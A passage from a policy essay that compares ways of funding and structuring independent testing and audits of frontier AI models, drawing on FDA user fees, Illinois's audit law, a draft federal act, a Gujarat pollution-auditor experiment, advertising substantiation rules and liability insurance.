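In an earlier example, the larger proposals for CAISSI's budget came after Anthropic released Mythos Preview and publicised its abilities. In June, the Commerce Department went further and put export controls on two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Anthropic, the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

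If so, an outside test led to the controls more directly than any warning did. The government used a power it already had, which costs much less than a testing programme. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it had to suspend access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month.

Such warnings may be sincere. Anthropic's models attracted close scrutiny, and the company temporarily lost access to its own customers. In late September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. A company that wanted only publicity could have issued the warning and kept selling.

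The other reading is that calling a model dangerous advertises its power. A buyer who hears that a model can break into well-defended networks may conclude that it can also handle difficult programming, and an investor may conclude that it is very valuable. Holding back a model can also be a smaller sacrifice than it looks, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months after holding back its predecessor. Four subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action alleging that the companies' slowdown was illegal coordination between competitors.

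Both readings can be true of the same company, and warnings can reduce public checking under either one. Johnson treated the companies' alarm as a reason to let them slow themselves down. Trump called the warnings a "hoax", then signed an accord under which the companies would arrange their own audits. Nearly every leading American developer signed it, and in Malhotra's experiments, industry-wide action reduced support for strict laws the most. A warning can therefore reassure people about the company while alarming them about the technology.

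A legislator can decide whether to pay for a test without knowing why a company issued a warning. If the model is as dangerous as the company says, the government needs to know before its release. If the company is exaggerating, an independent result could prevent an unnecessary ban.

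## Which funding rules keep checks going when confidence is high?

A legislature that sets a testing budget every year can cut it in any year when AI seems to work well. It can prevent such cuts by making companies pay for the checks or by requiring the checks by law. In the hospital example, the buyer paid for a test only if p × d × L was greater than c, so a fall in p, the estimated chance of a defect, could end the testing. A legal requirement removes p from the decision because the company must buy the test whatever it believes. Making companies liable for accidents leaves p in the decision but raises L.

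A confident legislature can still repeal a law, but it has to vote to do so, whereas a budget can fall behind because nobody thought about it. The Pentagon's test office survived Hegseth's cuts because Congress had written it into law.

### Fees from drug companies

By the early 1990s, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies can sell a new drug in the United States, often took more than two years to approve one. It had too few reviewers, and Congress would not pay for many more. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 made companies pay a fee with each application, and in return the FDA promised to meet deadlines for its reviews. A company owes the fee whether or not the FDA approves its drug, and in fiscal year 2026 the fee was about $4.7 million for an application with clinical data.

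The FDA planned to hire about 600 people with the first five years of fees, and its drug review staff roughly doubled in a little over a decade. Typical approval times fell from about two years to just over one. Fees now pay for about two-thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs.

A legislature could respond to fee income by cutting its own contribution by the same amount. The 1992 law is meant to prevent this by letting the FDA collect fees only if Congress keeps its funding above a floor that rises with inflation. However, the floor protected drug reviews better than the rest of the agency. In 2002, Congress's auditors at the GAO reported that the FDA's other activities had received a shrinking share of its staff and money.

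The fees also depend on Congress, which must authorise the FDA to collect and spend them in each year's appropriations act and must renew the fee law every five years. The current law expires in September 2027. During the government shutdown of October and November 2025, the FDA kept reviewing drugs with fees left over from earlier years, but it could not accept new applications that required a fee. Fee income does not guarantee jobs either. The health department cut about 3,500 FDA jobs in 2025, though it said that drug reviewers would keep theirs.

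The main objection to the fees is that an agency will go easy on companies that pay its salaries. The evidence for this is mixed. According to the GAO, safety problems led companies to withdraw 3.1% of the new drugs approved in the eight years before the fees and 3.5% of those approved in the eight years after. The difference, about four drugs per 1,000, could easily be chance. It could also be because more drugs were reaching Americans first, so their side effects appeared in the US first too.

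The deadlines that came with the fees may have done more harm than the fees themselves. In 2008, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The drugs approved just before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of a later safety withdrawal, though the confidence interval ran from 1.3 to 28 and FDA staff disputed the data. If the finding is right, accepting companies' money could be safer for an AI testing body than accepting their timetable.

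The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster access to drugs under the fee law had also saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They put the loss from drugs that companies later withdrew at no more than about 56,000 years. Delaying an AI model that helps doctors would do similar harm, though delaying one that helps people build weapons might not.

There is better evidence that the fees left monitoring short of money. At first, the FDA could spend them only on reviews before approval, because that was what the companies had agreed to pay for. Congress allowed some spending on newly approved drugs in 2002. Two years later, Merck withdrew Vioxx, a painkiller that millions of people had taken and that increased the risk of heart attacks. In 2006, the Institute of Medicine, a government adviser on health, concluded that the FDA lacked the resources to monitor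 drugs after approval, and said it would prefer new money to come from general taxes rather than fees. In 2007, Congress let the FDA spend fees on safety throughout a drug's time on the market. A fee for testing AI models before release could create the same gap in monitoring, and the gap would be more serious for AI because a model may behave differently outside a test.

Obernolte and Trahan's June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million a year for the American testing centre, then called CAISI, and let its director also charge fees to large developers and the organisations that verify their models. The fees could not exceed the cost of the centre's work under the Act's frontier AI provisions. They would go into a separate Treasury account, and the director could spend them "without further appropriation". This is stronger protection than the FDA has, because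 neither a shutdown nor a reluctant appropriations committee could stop the spending. But the section that creates the centre and its fees would expire after three years, so the fees would need renewal sooner than the FDA's, possibly when AI seemed to be working well.

A flat fee would favour the largest companies. Suppose the centre charged seven developers equal shares of the $84 million a year that IFP estimated it needs. Each would pay $12 million, or 2.4% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million. If the seven had combined revenue of $100 billion and paid in proportion to it, the same company would pay $420,000. The FDA deals with this problem by waiving the fee on a small company's first application.

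### Audits that developers buy

Illinois requires large AI developers to pay for their own audits, so the money never passes through a public budget. From January 2028, the state's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires an annual independent audit of any developer that has more than $500 million in yearly revenue and trains a frontier model (one that takes more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train). The developer chooses the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on what the auditor finds.

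LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records that the law passed the state senate 52 to 5 and the house 110 to 0. Legislators may find it easier to require checks when somebody else will pay for them, which would fit the polls in which Americans supported testing without having to say what they would cut to fund it. Developers must also cover the state's costs of running the law, through fees proportional to some measure of their size or activity.

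The auditor only checks whether a developer has followed the law, which includes following the safety framework that the developer wrote for itself. The law lists the subjects that a framework must cover, but a developer could set lenient thresholds and still pass. The auditor doesn't have to test a model. It gets access to unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on site and can restrict its notes. The developer must publish the report within 30 days, with redactions.

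Obernolte and Trahan's draft would go further by requiring large developers to retain a licensed "independent verification organization" every six months. This verifier would judge whether the developer's safety measures were adequate and whether the developer had followed its own rules. The draft defines adequate as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its risk of catastrophe. This is difficult to judge, so a verifier who wanted to please a client could decide in the client's favor.

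The developer would still choose and pay its verifier, but it could choose only an organisation that the American testing centre had licensed. To get a licence, an organisation would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and had good enough methods. The centre's director would have to revoke the licence if the organisation lost its independence, its methods became obsolete, or models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough. A lenient verifier would therefore risk its whole business. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, Illinois has no licensing system like this, and Virginia is only studying one.

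Anthropic has proposed both strong and weak versions of outside checking. Its June 2026 framework would require developers to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator, Quartz (2026) reported. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). In October, Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress. The Next Web reported that under this bill, evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

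A bill that doesn't license evaluators has some advantages. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that few organisations may qualify even for the Illinois audits, because financial auditors often know little about AI safety and AI safety researchers often lack auditing experience or independence. Requiring a licence would shrink that pool further, at least at first, and the few licensed firms could charge high prices. They might also lobby to keep competitors out. But if anyone can be an evaluator, a developer can shop for the most agreeable one, and buyers have to investigate the evaluator as well as check that the model passed.

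Cost is a weaker objection to these audits because both the Illinois law and the federal draft exempt developers with revenue of $500 million or less. Delay is also less of a concern than it is with drugs, since neither requires an audit before each release. The penalties may matter more. Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A large company could choose to pay those fines rather than face an embarrassing audit, unless courts counted a continuing failure as many violations. The federal draft would fine developers up to $1 million a day, or up to $365 million for a year without an audit.

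The draft's critics object more to its override of state laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written because it overrides so many of those laws. For three years, the draft would probably replace the Illinois audits with federal ones. Both the federal audits and the ban on state rules would then lapse unless Congress renewed them. Developers would presumably come back under state law, so some auditing might continue even if Congress did not act.

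The draft may never get that far. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that sources thought only a different bill, which three senators were still writing, had a chance before 2027.

### What happens when companies can't choose their auditors?

The best evidence on who should choose and pay an auditor comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure pollution and report to the regulator. On paper, auditors needed certification, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports.

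*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, which was less than it cost to take the measurements. A full audit of a typical textile plant would cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were apparently making up the readings.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants for two years. They randomly chose about half of the plants and changed four things for them:

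- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the engineers' more closely earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees for each audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

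Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant met the pollution standard. The new system reduced this by 80%, to about 6%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people. Pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly through reductions at the dirtiest plants, which were the most likely to face severe penalties once the regulator had accurate readings.

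Because Duflo and colleagues made the changes together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other. For example, higher pay without repeat measurements might have given auditors more money for the same false reports. Further analysis suggested that paying for accuracy helped in the second year, but that finding did not come from a randomised comparison.

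By this standard, the Illinois law looks weak. It bans payment by results, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient, and the audit rules don't stop a developer from replacing a strict one. The federal draft comes a little closer to the Gujarat system because the testing centre's director could order extra audits to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. But the developer would obtain those audits itself, so they would be a poor substitute for an unannounced visit by independent engineers.

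Randomly assigning auditors would be harder for AI than it was in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms took part in the first year. There are far fewer qualified AI auditors. Two competent engineers measuring the same chimney can expect similar results, but two AI auditors could honestly disagree about whether a safety framework was adequate. AI developers also worry more about protecting their models' secrets than most factory owners do about protecting theirs. A regulator could start with the parts of an audit that someone else can repeat, such as measuring a reported failure rate, and let developers veto an assigned auditor who had a conflict of interest.

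The experiment provides little evidence about whether funding would last, because Duflo and colleagues raised the money for the central fund themselves. In a permanent version, each company could pay a compulsory fee, which the regulator would pass to the auditor. This would combine the FDA's source of money with Gujarat's way of choosing auditors. It would also cost more than the old system, under which many companies had paid for near-automatic approval.

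### Evidence before advertising

Under American advertising law, a company must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. The FTC has applied this rule since a 1972 case about a Pfizer sunburn treatment, and evidence found afterwards is not a defence. If an advertisement says "tests prove" something, the company must already have those tests. If it doesn't mention specific evidence, the FTC decides how much is reasonable based on factors such as the harm a false claim would do, the cost of getting the evidence, and what experts in the field would expect.

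Under this rule, the more a company promises, the more it has to test, even if all its customers already believe it. This is the opposite of the effect that the hypothesis about reliability claims predicts. The company pays for the tests out of its marketing or research budget, so no legislature has to vote to fund them.

But the company has to pay only for evidence that supports its own claims. The rule does not require it to look for dangers it never mentions, publish its evidence, or use an independent tester. The rule also doesn't normally cover praise so vague that no reasonable buyer would take it as fact, so a company can avoid some testing by replacing "98% accurate" with "a new standard for safety", which tells buyers less. The usual reply is that buyers can ask for numbers, and competitors with good numbers will gladly advertise them.

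The rule also depends on enforcement. The FTC usually acts after an advertisement has run. It needs an annual appropriation to pay its lawyers, so a confident Congress could keep the rule but cut the money for enforcing it. Competitors can also sue over false advertising, but they generally have to prove that a claim is false or misleading, not just that the advertiser lacked evidence. This can mean paying for their own test of a rival's product.

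Illinois's new law has a narrower rule about what developers say. The text that passed the General Assembly bars a frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from its models, except for statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that had tested very little might still qualify for this exception, though the less it had tested, the harder it would be to call a confident statement reasonable.

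Testers have their own rules to stop companies from presenting a test result as an endorsement. NIST, the American measurement institute, accredits laboratories, whose clients may not use a test report to claim that NIST or the government endorses their product. Consumer Reports, a non-profit magazine that tests household goods, goes further and forbids companies to use its ratings in advertisements. It buys the products it tests and relies heavily on subscriptions and donations, so it can anger manufacturers without putting much of its income at risk.

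Rules that stop sellers from quoting test results don't pay for any tests. They can reduce a tester's income, since a seller will usually pay more for a result it can quote. They are meant to keep buyers from concluding from a narrow result that nothing else needs checking. They are hard to enforce. In 1983, a federal appeals court let the maker of Regina vacuum cleaners quote a favourable Consumer Reports review in its television advertisements, against the magazine's wishes.

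### Making developers pay for failures

If a developer has to compensate everyone its system harms, it has a reason to buy any test that costs less than the harm it prevents. In the earlier example of free riding, ten hospital groups each left a useful test to the others. A developer liable to all ten would count all of their losses and might buy the test itself, without instructions from a regulator or funding from Congress.

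But liability protects testing from overconfidence less than an audit requirement does. If the developer's managers believe their own marketing, they will underestimate p and buy too few tests, no matter how large the possible damages are. They may also expect to avoid paying damages, because victims have to show that the system caused their loss and, in many cases, that the developer was careless. If only half of the victims would succeed, the developer has a reason to count only half of the harm.

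When potential losses are very large, a company may also underfund testing because it can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a defect that would cause $50 billion of damage, and a $10 million test would find the defect half the time. The test is worth 0.001 × 0.5 × $50 billion, or $25 million, to society. But if the developer has only $5 billion to lose, the test is worth $2.5 million to it, so it won't buy the test. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. A start-up with few assets may be closer to being judgment-proof than an established company, even if their models are equally dangerous.

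Compulsory insurance can help with both problems. An insurer has its own money at stake and less reason to believe the marketing, so it can refuse to cover a developer, or charge the developer more, until somebody has tested the model. Hartford Steam Boiler has insured boilers since 1866 and sends engineers to inspect them. Car insurers pay for IIHS, which checked Waymo's safety record independently.

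However, rare disasters produce too few claims for insurers to set accurate prices. After several quiet years, insurers may compete for customers by charging less and inspecting less, the same mistake a confident legislature would make. They can also leave the market. Since January 2026, standard policy wording has let American insurers exclude generative AI harms from ordinary business liability cover, and insurers that do so have no reason to pay for tests of that risk.

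The American nuclear industry shares losses that are too large for a single company. The law requires each large reactor site to have $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all the country's reactors must contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion. Each owner therefore has a financial reason to want the others inspected. Because of the limit, the arrangement doesn't fully cover the worst accidents. A similar pool for AI would have fewer members, and they might use inspections to learn each other's secrets unless an outside body did the inspecting.

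By contrast, Obernolte and Trahan's draft would make licensed verifiers immune from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed, except for deaths or serious injuries that resulted from wilful misconduct. One lawsuit over a $50 billion disaster could bankrupt any verifier, and few people would start such a business without protection. But immunity also removes much of a verifier's incentive to be careful. The threat of losing its licence would have to replace the threat of a lawsuit, and the testing centre would need enough staff to make that threat believable. Requiring verifiers to carry insurance up to a fixed limit would preserve some of the incentive without exposing them to unlimited claims.

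Strict liability and compulsory insurance can favour large developers, which can absorb a loss or negotiate a cheaper policy. Exempting small developers would help them compete, but they are also the least able to pay for an accident. Basing the required cover on how dangerous a model is, rather than on its developer's revenue, would at least spare small companies with harmless products.

### Comparing the arrangements

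The last column of this table concerns only the money for checking. A rule can protect that money well and still let the company choose a lenient tester.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the tester | Exposure to annual budget decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The American testing centre today | Taxpayers | The government | High |
| American drug reviews | Mostly drug companies | The FDA reviews the evidence itself | Moderate, as Congress must release the fees each year |
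| Illinois audits | The developer | The developer | Low for the audits |
| Draft Great American AI Act | The developer | The developer, from a licensed list | Low for audits and fees, but both expire after three years |
| Gujarat experiment | A central research fund | Researchers, at random | Not tested |
| Evidence for advertising | The advertiser | The advertiser | None for the tests, but high for FTC enforcement |
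| Liability and insurance | The developer or its insurer | The developer or its insurer | None, but spending can fall with confidence |
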